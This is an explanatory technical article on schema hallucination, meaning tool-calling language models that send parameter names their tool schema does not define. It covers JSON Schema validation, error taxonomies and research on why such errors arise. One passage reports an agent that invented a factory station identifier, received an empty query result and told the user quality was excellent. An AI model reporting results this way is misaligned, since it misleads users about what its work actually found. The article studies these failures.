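# Schema hallucination in tool-calling language models

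## What schema hallucination is and how it differs from other tool-call errors

Schema hallucination occurs when a language model calls a tool with a parameter name that is not in the tool's schema. A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as a weather lookup or a command that edits a file. The program supplies a tool definition, which contains the tool's name, a description in words, and a schema that lists the parameters the tool accepts in machine-readable form. To use the tool, the model writes a call with a value, known as an argument, for each parameter it fills in.

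The rest of such a call is often correct. In *Better Models*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 using the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. The tool takes a list of edits, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, both texts were correct to the byte, but the model had added an extra key after them, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, which Pi's tool does not have. Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry.

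### From definition to executed call

A tool call is text until a program runs it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls.

In the first step, the provider turns the tool definitions into part of the prompt. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, using a syntax it trained the model on. The definitions therefore take up room in the model's context, and the customer pays for them as input. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, its interface builds a system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer wrote.

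The model then writes its call in the format set by the prompt and its training. Anthropic's template asks for strings and numbers as they are, and for lists and objects in JSON, a common notation that writes data as named values inside braces. The surrounding markup looks like XML but need not be valid XML, and the receiving software parses it with regular expressions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of tool hallucination, used a simpler format in which the prompt lists the functions and asks for a JSON object, containing a function name and its arguments, between a pair of tags. The prompt also forbids the model to use any unlisted tool, but no mechanism enforces this.

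The harness, which is the software around the model, then parses the text, validates the finished call by comparing it with the schema, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. If validation fails, the model usually receives an error message and tries again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools to models. Its specification (2025) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and recommends that the harness pass validation errors to the model so that it can correct itself.

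The model writes the parameter names in a call piece by piece, as it writes everything else, and no separate step copies them from the schema. The schema in the prompt only makes the right names more likely, unless the provider uses constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the schema. Without this constraint, as Ronacher puts it, the model is "merely following a learned convention".

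### What a schema permits

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. It comes from Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, a study of how tool-using models fill in parameters. One of their tools, `get_autocomplete`, returns search suggestions. It takes the search text under the name `q` and a country abbreviation under the name `region`. In JSON Schema, the usual notation for tool parameters, its schema could look like this:

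```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "q": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Text to complete"
    },
    "region": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Country abbreviation, such as AU or US"
    }
  },
  "required": ["q"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each key under `properties` is a parameter name, and it maps to a small schema for that parameter's value. The `required` list holds the names that every call must contain. The last line sets `additionalProperties` to `false`, which forbids any name not listed under `properties`.

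The line `"additionalProperties": false` is easy to leave out of a schema. Without it, additional properties are valid by default, according to JSON Schema's official reference, *object*. A call to `get_autocomplete` with an invented `limit` next to `q` and `region` would then pass validation. The validator would be working correctly, since a list of properties in JSON Schema constrains only the properties it names.

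OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation show how this can go wrong. Both use an example tool named `get_weather`. OpenAI's version requires two parameters, `location` and `units`, and sets `additionalProperties` to false. Anthropic's version has `location` and the singular `unit`, requires only `location`, and doesn't set `additionalProperties`. Suppose a model asks for Celsius by sending `units` to the Anthropic version. The call is valid because `location` is present, `unit` is optional, and the schema allows extra parameters. If the tool ignores parameters it doesn't recognize, it drops the request for Celsius and returns the temperature in its default unit without an error.

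The keyword also applies to only one object at a time, so closing the outer object leaves any object inside it open. In Ronacher's case, the invented keys were inside the individual edits, one level down, and a schema closed only at the top would have allowed them. OpenAI's strict mode, which applies constrained decoding to tool calls, therefore requires `false` on every object in the schema.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the same default. According to a draft of its specification, a schema containing only `"type": "object"` accepts any object, and the draft recommends adding `"additionalProperties": false` for tools without parameters. A server can therefore validate every input, as required, and still accept parameter names that its schema doesn't list.

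### Substituted names and added parameters

The error has a compact definition. Let $D$ be the set of names under `properties`, $R$ the subset of them that `required` lists, and $C$ the set of names in the call. The call contains a schema hallucination when

$$C \setminus D \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when something remains after striking from the call every name that the schema contains. A missing required parameter is a difference in the other direction, $R \setminus C \neq \varnothing$. With nested parameters the comparison runs object by object. In Pi's tool, `path` is a legal name at the top level and would be an invented one inside an edit.

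The definition covers only names, regardless of where they came from. A model might send `limit` because the underlying service's public documentation includes it, even though the developer left it out of the tool definition. Calling that a hallucination stretches the word a little, but a harness that has only the schema cannot distinguish it from an invented name. Some schemas also leave names open on purpose. For instance, a developer can set `additionalProperties` to a schema that accepts any extra key whose value is a string, instead of setting it to `false`. The error cannot occur at that level of the call because any name is allowed there.

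Two rather different mistakes satisfy the formula. In the example that Xiong and colleagues draw, a user asks for suggestions related to "Bonds" for Australia. The correct call has these arguments:

```json
{"q": "Bonds", "region": "AU"}
```

The model sends these instead, and the call fails:

```json
{"query": "Bonds", "region": "AU"}
```

Here $C \setminus D$ is {`query`} and $R \setminus C$ is {`q`}. `query` is a substituted name, used in place of the real name `q`, so one error produces both an invented name and a missing parameter. Ronacher's `requireUnique` is an added parameter. That call already has every required parameter, so $R \setminus C$ is empty.

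Deleting the invented name distinguishes an added parameter from a substituted name. The edit is still complete and correct without `requireUnique`, but deleting `query` removes the search text. Software that discards unknown keys therefore fully repairs an added parameter, while a substituted name needs something that maps `query` onto `q`. The deletion test also settles the weather example, where the set difference alone would mislead. No required parameter is missing, because `unit` was optional, but deleting `units` loses what the user asked for, so it is a substituted name.

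### One call, failing in different ways

Other tool-call errors can look similar in a log but need different checks. The table shows the call to `get_autocomplete` with each error in turn.

| Error | Arguments | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable syntax | `{"q": "Bonds", "region": "AU"` | The parser, since the closing brace is missing |
| Wrong type | `{"q": 7, "region": "AU"}` | Validation, through `type` |
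| Missing parameter | `{"region": "AU"}` | Validation, through `required` |
| Substituted name | `{"query": "Bonds", "region": "AU"}` | Validation, through `required`, and through `additionalProperties` if it is false |
| Added parameter | `{"q": "Bonds", "region": "AU", "limit": 5}` | Validation, only if `additionalProperties` is false |
| Wrong value | `{"q": "Bonds", "region": "US"}` | Nothing in this schema |

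The rows differ in how much a checker has to know to detect the error. A syntax error breaks the grammar of JSON, so a parser can find it without knowing which tool the call is for. The call with `query` is valid JSON and would be valid for some other search tool, so a checker needs this tool's schema to see that it is wrong. The schema isn't enough to catch the error in the last row, because "US" is a string and a country abbreviation. To catch that one, a checker also needs the user's request, which concerned Australia.

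The two middle rows differ if the developer leaves out `additionalProperties`. Validation still rejects the call with `query`, because the required `q` is missing, and the error message can include the name of the parameter to supply. The call with `limit` passes, because only a ban on undeclared parameters would catch it. A call that substitutes another name for an optional parameter, such as `unit`, also passes, because no required parameter is missing.

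When a harness skips validation, the outcome depends on details of the tool's code. OpenAI's guide includes a sample program around a function, `get_horoscope`, with a single parameter, `sign`. The program parses the arguments, takes out `sign` and passes it on, with no validation step in between. An added parameter would simply go unread. A substituted name, say `star_sign`, would stop the Python version with an error. The JavaScript version would carry on and return a horoscope for "undefined". (Strict mode, which most of the guide's samples switch on, is there to prevent this.)

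Researchers who build their own checkers often use stricter rules than the JSON Schema default. The rule-based validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a method for improving long-context tool calls, checks that the function exists, that the argument names match the defined ones and include every required one, and that the values have the right types. The check on argument names rejects any argument the schema doesn't define, even if `additionalProperties` allows it. A call counted as an error in a paper can therefore be valid in production.

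Wrong values are harder to distinguish from schema hallucination because people describe both as "hallucinated parameters". Xiong and colleagues include a borderline case in which the model fills `region` with "Australia" where the tool requires an abbreviation. The value is a string, so it would pass validation against the schema above, and the call fails at the tool. An `enum`, the JSON Schema keyword for a fixed list of permitted values, would let validation catch that mistake, but not a wrong value that is on the list, such as "US".

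*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, describes a purer case. A Qwen3-32B model had twelve analytics tools for a factory, all with unconstrained text parameters, and was asked for the non-conformance trends of the bonding station. The model filled in the station identifier "BOND-1", which did not exist. The query returned zero rows, and the model reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 calls with unconstrained parameters, the model fabricated 43% of the identifier values. A strict validator can reject an invented parameter name, but in a call like this every parameter name can be correct. The tool then runs normally, and its empty result looks like evidence that the station had no quality problems.

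Missing information in the user's request seems to lead to invented values in particular. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on tool calls, among other tasks, and perturbed the requests in several ways. Accuracy fell most when the request left out information the tool needed, because the models tended to make up the value instead of withholding the call. One sample answer in the paper has both a wrong value and a wrong parameter name. The tool's `location` parameter takes coordinates, but the answer supplies the wrong coordinates under the name `coordinates`. The paper's comment on the sample concerns the town's real position. The name may be a slip in the write-up, but as printed it is a substituted name, which a check on values alone would miss.

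Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, classify calls in nearly the same way as the table, but add a class for calls that the model should not have made at all. They note that code can detect some of these errors and constrained decoding can prevent some, while wrong values and unnecessary calls are difficult to detect by traditional means. Invented names are among the errors that can be detected or prevented, provided that someone has closed the schema or written the check.

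### What researchers have called it

Researchers have used several names for the error and defined each differently. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write calls to machine-learning libraries and measured how often it and its rivals hallucinated. Their program parsed each generated call into a syntax tree and looked for a match in a database of real interfaces. They counted a call that matched nothing as a hallucination, which they described as "invoking an entirely imagined tool". In one of their examples, GPT-4 recommends a speech-recognition model that does not exist. They classed incorrect use of a real interface as an "error", so the slip from `q` to `query` would not have counted as hallucination. They also left optional arguments out of the comparison, so an invented extra argument might not have counted as either a hallucination or an error.

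Two years later, *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the word more broadly, dividing "tool hallucination" into selecting the wrong tool and misusing the right one. It splits the second class, "tool usage hallucination", into content hallucination, which covers fabricated values, and format hallucination, which covers invalid JSON, incorrect parameter names, missing parameters and wrong types. This split follows the paper's detection method, which uses rules for structural errors and GPT-4o as a judge for errors that depend on meaning. That is sensible for building a detector, but the rate of format hallucination reveals little about how often a model invents parameter names, since a model that forgets closing braces and one that writes `query` for `q` could have the same rate.

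Xiong and colleagues put invented parameter names in their own category, "hallucination name". It is one of five categories they derived from records of a model called ToolLLaMA using tools. Three annotators labelled the parameter errors in these records and revised the labels until their agreement was almost perfect (a Cohen's kappa above 0.9). The category most easily confused with schema hallucination is "redundant information", where the model fills in a parameter that the tool recognises but the user never mentioned, such as a cap on the number of results. For example, sending the `limit` parameter from the table unasked is redundant information if the schema lists it and a hallucinated name if the schema does not. Their definition also says that a hallucinated name prevents the tool from being correctly invoked. That was true of the calls they studied, but it does not hold where the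 schema is open or where the harness discards unknown keys, as Ronacher reports that Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, does.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, prefer "schema misalignment", the only one of these terms that implies a theory of the cause. They suggest that a model faced with unfamiliar names falls back on the naming conventions it learned in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. They focus on invented tool names but count invented parameters too. Yeats and colleagues also put invented tools and invented parameters into a single class. Inventing a tool is closely related to schema hallucination, but a harness has to handle it differently because a nonexistent tool has no schema to check the call against.

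Figures published under these terms are therefore not interchangeable. "Schema hallucination", in the narrow sense of an undeclared parameter name, is almost exactly what Xiong and colleagues call "hallucination name". The other terms include this error and others.

### Four views of cause and remedy

There are four main views of why models send undeclared names and what to do about it. One is that training habits override the tool definition. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is names in the pretraining text, while Ronacher suspects later training on tools shaped like those of Claude Code. Another is that vague or incomplete documentation leaves the model to guess, although Xiong and colleagues found that deliberately damaging the documentation had little effect on the rate of invented names. Advocates of constrained decoding would prevent the model from writing undeclared names, whatever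 the cause, and OpenAI recommends always leaving its strict mode on. Others would leave the model as it is and handle undeclared names in the harness and the server, which can discard an unknown key, translate it into the intended one, or reject the call with an error message that helps the model correct it.

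## The view that training habits override the tool definition

A model that sends `query` to a search tool whose parameter is `q` has used a name that would be correct for many other search tools. On the training view, this happens because the model has learned what a search tool or a file editor usually looks like, and it sometimes writes the usual parameter names instead of the ones in the prompt. The wrong name then shows where the tool's definition differs from the version the model learned.

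This view would explain why invented names tend to be ordinary programming vocabulary, like `coordinates` or `matchCase`, rather than gibberish. It also predicts that errors should concentrate on tools with unusual names or shapes. A stronger model could even do worse than a weaker one, because more practice with one kind of tool would strengthen the habit along with the model's other abilities. Ronacher's case looks like an example of this, which shouldn't happen if schema hallucination is simply a lack of ability.

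A model could acquire the habit in pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, it picks up conventional names from code and documentation. In post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, developers have the model practise with particular tools, often through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Lee and colleagues' evidence concerns pretraining, and Ronacher's concerns post-training.

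### Renaming tools to suit the model

If pretraining is the source, giving a tool names the model already tends to produce should reduce the error without further training. Lee and colleagues tested this with PA-Tool (Pretraining-Aligned Tool Schema Generation). They could not look up which names were in a model's training data, so they used a signal from research on contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. When a piece of text appears many times in the training data, the model's outputs are nearly identical each time it tries to generate that text, a clustering called peakedness.

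PA-Tool handles one tool or parameter at a time. It shows the model the component's description and asks for a name, 32 times over, with the sampling temperature at 0.4 so that the answers vary a little. It also asks once at temperature zero, which always takes the likeliest next token. Each of the 32 candidates $s_i$ then gets a peakedness score, which is the number of other candidates that are nearly the same:

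$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{I}\big(d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other, $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The candidate with the highest score becomes the new name. If several tie, the new name is the one closest to the temperature-zero answer.

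For example, the `region` parameter of `get_autocomplete` has the description "Country abbreviation, such as AU or US". Suppose the model proposes eight names for it instead of 32. The longest, `country_codes`, has 13 characters, so the threshold is 2.6 and two names count as near-duplicates if they are at most two edits apart.

| Candidate | Times proposed | Peakedness |
|---|---|---|
| `country` | 3 | 2 |
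| `country_code` | 2 | 3 |
| `countryCode` | 1 | 2 |
| `country_codes` | 1 | 2 |
| `iso_code` | 1 | 0 |

Each copy of `country` has only the other two copies nearby. Each copy of `country_code` has `country_codes` (one edit away), `countryCode` (two edits away) and the other copy of `country_code` nearby, so `country_code` is chosen with a score of 3 even though `country` came up more often. The schema in the prompt would then use `country_code`, and a lookup table would change it back to `region` before the call reaches the real tool. The model needs no training, and renaming all the tools in a benchmark took between 8 and 16 seconds.

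Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on four small open models (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B), using two benchmarks. MetaTool, with 4,287 cases, tests only the choice of tool, while RoTBench, with 105 cases, tests the choice of tool and then the parameters. Llama3.2-3B made the largest gain, from 43.6% to 60.6%, on MetaTool questions where the model had to say that no listed tool was suitable. On RoTBench, Llama3.1-8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of single-turn cases, up from 58.1%.

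They also sorted Llama3.1-8B's wrong answers on MetaTool by type, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Answers that named a plausible but nonexistent tool fell by 80%. The other errors, in which the model picked a real tool that was wrong for the job, fell by about 20%.

### How much of this carries over to parameters

The 80% figure is the most striking number in favour of the pretraining account, but it covers only invented tool names, in one model on one benchmark. Even for tool names, it may not hold on other benchmarks. On τ-Bench, where the model plays a customer-service agent in a simulated shop, the same model's errors of this type fell by about 15%, from 115 to 98.

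The gains were much smaller for parameters. Among the four main models, the largest improvement in identifying the right parameters was 4.3 points, for Qwen2.5-3B in multi-turn conversations (from 10.0% to 14.3%). In the 105 single-turn cases, renaming increased the number of correct tools Llama3.1-8B chose from 61 to 72, but the number of correct sets of parameters only from 18 to 19.

In an ablation, Lee and colleagues renamed the parameters but not the tools. Llama3.2-3B improved from 20.0% to 23.8% on single-turn cases, a gain of four cases, and Llama3.1-8B did not change. Results on eight further models were better but uneven. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-1.7B each gained 10.5 points on single-turn parameters from the full renaming, while Qwen3-4B lost 2.9. The measure checks only whether the model identified the required set of parameters, so it doesn't distinguish an invented name from an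 omitted one.

Another problem, which also affects the tool-name results, is that PA-Tool's names might work because they are familiar to the model or just because they are better names. For example, PA-Tool renamed MetaTool's `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into large letters drawn with characters, to `ascii_converter`. A new employee would probably also do better with the new name, and that would not be evidence of a habit. Three people with software experience compared the old and new names of all 199 tools without knowing which was which. They preferred the new name in just over half of their judgments and the old one in about a tenth. Names that two PhD-level annotators wrote by hand also did nearly as well as PA-Tool's on some tasks. With Llama3.1-8B, for example, they scored 69.3% on telling similar tools apart, against 70.4% for PA-Tool's names and 61.5% for the originals.

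Lee and colleagues have some evidence specific to habit. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on about 2,500 MetaTool examples and then renamed the tools. Renaming still raised the fine-tuned model's score from 82.8% to 89.9% on questions that needed several tools, but it didn't help on questions with no suitable tool. They take this to mean that fine-tuning leaves the older naming preferences in place. They also found that training models repeatedly on a set of tool schemas raised peakedness by up to 25.8%, which fits the method's assumption that exposure raises peakedness. The method also depends on the converse, that a name with high peakedness was common in pretraining, which is harder to check without access to the pretraining data.

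Overall, the experiments make it likely that familiar tool names help small models, and they leave it open how much familiar parameter names do.

### The Pi edit tool

The best-known case for a post-training habit comes from a much larger model. In July 2026 Ronacher was investigating a problem report about Pi, the coding agent whose edit tool rejected calls with extra keys. He found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's newest models, added extra keys, while none of the older Claude models did. He had expected newer models to make this error less often, because Opus 4.5 had adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out.

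The extra keys varied widely. Besides `requireUnique` and `matchCase`, Ronacher saw `type`, `id`, `kind`, `in_file`, `forceMatchCount`, `children`, `notes` and `cost`. Sometimes the model added a second pair of text fields, both empty, with names like `oldText2` and `newText2`.

The error was hard to reproduce. A fresh session with a single request to edit a file never triggered it. It occurred only after a longer history in which the model had read files, worked out what was wrong and then composed an edit of several lines, and only some of these histories triggered it. Ronacher reproduced the error using transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 got about 20% of its edit calls wrong.

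He then changed one condition at a time. Removing the thinking blocks, which hold the model's reasoning from earlier turns, halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode brought it to zero in his runs. He found no such error in the OpenAI Codex models available to him, which were all but the newest.

The 20% error rate comes from one session already known to cause trouble, so it is weak evidence of how often the error occurs in ordinary use. Ronacher does not report how many trials he ran on either the failing models or the older ones that passed. He left out Fable, another Anthropic model, because he suspected that the service might silently send his requests to Opus.

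### The forgiving-harness hypothesis

Ronacher's explanation is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code is closed source, but its compressed code runs on the user's machine, and he read through it. He found that it drops unknown keys, retries malformed calls, fixes broken Unicode and converts values of the wrong type. It also accepts alternative parameter names, such as `old_str` for the official `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`.

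Suppose a model is trained with reinforcement learning in a harness like that. It attempts the same bug fix several times, and in half of the attempts it adds a stray `notes` key to an edit. The harness removes the key and applies the edit, the tests pass, and all of the attempts earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward attempts more likely, so when the rewards are equal it doesn't discourage the extra key. In Pi, which rejects unknown keys, the same habit causes a failed call.

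This explains why the habit would survive training, but not where the keys come from or why they became more common in newer models, since a mistake that training doesn't penalize has no particular reason to increase. Ronacher's further guess involves Claude Code's edit tool, which is flat, with a file path, an old string, a new string and one optional flag, `replace_all`. A model that has used it thousands of times may have learned that an edit consists of two texts and possibly one more thing. Pi's edits have the two texts but no third field, so the model has no learned name for it and makes up a new one each time. That would account for the variety. If the model were copying field names from Claude Code's tool, `replace_all` and `old_string` should turn up repeatedly, but neither is among the keys he lists.

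He also points out that the error happens just after the model has finished a long string, often hundreds of tokens of escaped code. The model must then write either a closing brace or a comma, which commits it to another key. A slight bias towards adding another field would matter most at this point, and might never show up in a short edit in a fresh session.

Ronacher is inferring all of this from outside Anthropic. He can see what Claude Code accepts, but not which harness Anthropic used in training or what it rewarded, and he presents the idea as his strongest hypothesis. Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly.

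One part of it does have support in Anthropic's own documentation. For a few common jobs, including editing files and running shell commands, Anthropic publishes ready-made tool schemas and describes them as "trained-in". According to the documentation, Claude has practised on thousands of successful runs with exactly these schemas, so it calls the tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing. That settles the premise that training favours particular tool shapes. It does not settle whether the training harness was forgiving, although if a successful run just means a completed task, then a run with a few silently repaired calls would count as one. (Ronacher notes that the published text editor tool has a different format from the one inside Claude Code, so Claude may have learned more than one house style.)

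Writing about the Pi case, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recalled that OpenAI has said it trains its models to use its own edit tool, `apply_patch`. He wondered whether independent coding agents should now offer several edit tools and pick the one that suits the model. But the Codex models that Ronacher tested did not make the error with Pi's tool, so training on a company's own tool is probably not enough to cause it. The additional factor could be the forgiving harness or a difference in how the two companies encode and constrain tool calls.

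### Telling a habit from inattention

An invented name alone does not show that training habits overrode the tool definition, because a model that failed to attend to the schema could also produce a plausible name. In a long context, the definition may be far back among much other material, and the model may fill the gap with a plausible guess.

Inattention and habit lead to different predictions. An inattentive model should improve once an error message gives it the right names, whereas a model with a strong habit may keep using the old name. A habit should also appear only after the training that supposedly caused it, and the wrong names should come from that training.

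Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, though for action names and not for parameters. They studied agents fine-tuned on recorded runs of a stronger model. In 16 simulated environments, they changed only the names of the available actions, keeping each action's full description and behavior the same. In one version the new names were synonyms, and in another they were meaningless tokens.

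Scores fell sharply for some of the fine-tuned agents. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the largest AgentLM model, a fine-tuned Llama 2, fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and to 0 with meaningless tokens. Models without this fine-tuning mostly stayed close to their original scores. One exception was GPT-5-mini, which handled the synonyms in WebShop but fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with the meaningless tokens.

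The agents' errors are more informative than their scores. In WebShop, Gu and colleagues had renamed `click` to `press`, but the fine-tuned agent kept writing `click` even though the environment's messages listed only `find` and `press` as valid. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, another agent kept writing "go to" after repeated messages that the action was invalid. In the three environments where the problem was worst, fine-tuned agents regularly used the old names, while agents without the fine-tuning almost never did. Inattention does not easily explain this pattern, because the wrong names were the ones from training and the agents kept using them despite the error messages.

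Gu and colleagues also measured the preference directly, by offering both names at once. Each action was available under its old name and under a synonym, and they counted how often the agent used each. They call the result Interface Reliance:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

The IR is the geometric mean, over $K$ tasks, of the ratio of old-name calls to new-name calls, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. A value of 1 means no preference between the names. If an agent makes nine old-name calls and no new-name calls in one task, and four of each in another, the ratios are 10 and 1 and the IR is about 3.2.

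In ALFWorld, the 13-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 15.5, while two models without the fine-tuning scored 0.96 and 1.23. In SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Gemma3-4b went from 0.88 before fine-tuning to 7.69 after it. In many other environments, though, scores stayed near 1 after fine-tuning. In WebShop, the large AgentLM scored 0.93, which suggests no preference for the old names, yet it performed very poorly when only the new names were available. This may be partly because of how the score was calculated. Gu and colleagues ran each test twice with the order of the names reversed and averaged the counts, so an agent that always took whichever name came first would also score about 1.

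More training does not always strengthen the habit. Gu and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B through eight rounds of fine-tuning. In a database environment, its score at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, as one would expect if the habit were growing. With further training, its score with the new names recovered, though it recovered less in an operating-system environment.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain in *One Task, Many Interfaces* why ordinary training permits such habits. As long as the interface stays the same, a model that reads the definitions and a model that relies on familiar names make the same calls and earn the same reward. This is a more general version of Ronacher's argument, and it applies even in a strict harness. A strict harness would penalise invented keys in the training tools, but it wouldn't teach the model to check the schema of a tool it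 has never seen.

The same experiments also provide the best evidence against a strong form of the training view. Tajdini and colleagues took single-turn requests from a standard function-calling benchmark and replaced every name with a neutral one, so that `forecast(city, date)` became `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. No model has a habit of calling a city `arg_01`, so if habits routinely overrode the definition, models that had not trained on such names should have done badly. Instead, the share of fully correct calls fell only slightly, from 63.7% to 61.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. After ordinary reinforcement learning on tool use, the drops were 2.6 and 0.2 points. So even a small model can usually copy an unfamiliar parameter name from the definition when the request is short and the definition is close by. Ronacher's failure to trigger the error in a fresh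 session is consistent with this.

That leaves the Pi case somewhere in between. The difference between old and new Claude models points to training. So does the fact that Opus 4.8 wrote `oldText` and `newText` correctly, which it could hardly have done without using the schema. On the other hand, a habit that sits in the weights should be there in every session, and this one needed a long history and became half as frequent without the old thinking blocks. A plausible reading is that the habit is weak, and shows only when a long context has also weakened the schema's influence. In that case habit and inattention are two contributors to the same error. (Researchers have also trained probes on models' hidden states to detect wrong calls, which is another way of asking what the model registers.)

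Three experiments could further separate these explanations. One would replay Baudis's session with Pi's edit tool rewritten to match the shape of Claude Code's, which is flat and has a `replace_all` flag. If the extra keys come from a learned shape, most of them should disappear, even though the session would be just as long. Another would apply the two-name test to parameters, using a search tool that accepts both `q` and `query`. The most direct experiment would train two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one in a harness that drops unknown keys and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both an unfamiliar tool.

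### Training with the names masked

If models rely on familiar names instead of the tool definition, one remedy is to remove those names during training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hammer* for a family of small function-calling models. They replaced the function and parameter names in the training examples with random strings, and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised the default values and moved them into the descriptions. To get such an example right, the model has to use each parameter's description and copy its meaningless name exactly.

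The Hammer paper first tested whether an existing model relied on names. It evaluated xLAM-1B-fc, a small function-calling model, on a test set with the names masked and the descriptions left complete. The model's performance dropped significantly, while Hammer's dropped much less under the same conditions. The paper also varied the share of masked training examples. More masking slowed learning on the benchmark that the training data came from, but improved results on a different one. This would be expected if some of the ordinary progress in training consists of memorising names.

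Later results suggest that masking function names helps only modestly on standard benchmarks. *ToolPRM* (2025) describes a model that guides another model while it writes a function call. Masking function names in part of the guiding model's training data raised the average score on a common benchmark from 84.90 to 85.61. Standard benchmarks are a weak test of masking, however, because most of their tools have conventional names, and training habits give the right answer for those tools.

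Tajdini and colleagues extend this idea by using the neutral names in deployment as well as in training. An adapter translates each call back, so the original names never reach the model. They also train the model to choose the same tool when the tools' names and order change. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM model's WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` were renamed `find` and `press`. After training with neutral and shuffled names, the model scored 76.0 with the same synonyms. The training therefore removed the habit, and the model had already been able to do the task under the new names.

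Masked training did not help with misleading names. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, the model scored zero both before and after the training. This is why they keep the adapter. The result also suggests that masked training reduces the model's dependence on a particular name but does not stop it from taking a name at its ordinary meaning.

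The evidence from masking is limited for invented parameters in particular. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Tajdini and colleagues measured how often the arguments were wrong in calls where the model had chosen the right tool. The rate was 12.07% after ordinary training and 11.61% after training with neutral names. Their extra training objective compares only the choice of tool, so they did not expect it to improve arguments. But the model had also practised with neutral argument names, and that made little difference either. The figure combines wrong names and wrong values, so it cannot show whether the model invented fewer parameters. Perhaps most of the failures were wrong values, which practice with names would not fix.

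## The view that the tool definition is at fault

A model's only information about a tool comes from the tool definition and the conversation, not from the code behind the tool. If the definition is vague, outdated or wrong, the model has to generate calls without the details it needs, and it will sometimes use names the tool doesn't accept. On this view, whoever wrote the definition is at fault, and the remedy is a better definition.

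*Hallucinated values for tool calls*, a bug report by Kellermann for the website-building system Drupal, describes a case that fits this view. Kellermann had given a chatbot several tools with descriptions of their parameters, but the model regularly sent wrong parameter names, such as `date` where the tool expected `from`, and Drupal rejected the calls. Kellermann had tried several models and asked what the cause could be.

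The report does not settle whether the tool definition is at fault. `from` is a poor name for a date because it could also mean a sender or a place of departure, so a model might reasonably substitute a clearer name. But the parameters had descriptions, and `date` is also the name a model would produce by default.

### How a definition could lead to an invented name

Many bad tool definitions cannot cause schema hallucination. A model that copies its parameter names from the schema never hallucinates them, however bad the schema is. For example, if a search service renames `q` to `query` but its published schema still lists `q`, a model that follows the schema will send `q`. The call will fail even though the model didn't make up a parameter.

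A definition can be the cause only if it makes the model more likely to use a name outside the schema. It might contradict itself, as when a developer renames a parameter in the schema but leaves the old name in an example. It might also use a misleading name, and `from` may be one.

A tool definition might also leave out parameter names. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. Some tools for opening a GitHub issue take a single parameter called `params_dict`, whose schema allows any keys and lists none. These tools expect `owner`, `repo`, `title` and `body` inside it, and the model has to guess those names unless the description mentions them. Because the schema allows any keys, a wrong guess wouldn't count as a schema hallucination, but the call could still fail.

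Guessing a tool's parameters is risky because they vary so much between similar tools. Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. The most common set (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`) appeared in only 14.8% of the tools.

### How good real definitions are

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to judge whether the definitions of 19,200 tools matched the code behind them. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one mismatched tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. In a sample of 400 that they checked by hand, the method was right about 97% of the time.

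The mismatches concern what a tool does, so these numbers support the documentation view less strongly than they may appear to. In the most common type, at 35.4% of cases, the description overstated what the code did. In another case, a tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. A model that calls it for a forecast will fail even if every parameter name is correct. Shi and colleagues' classification has no category for wrong parameter names, so their 9.93% is not an estimate of how many definitions could cause schema hallucination.

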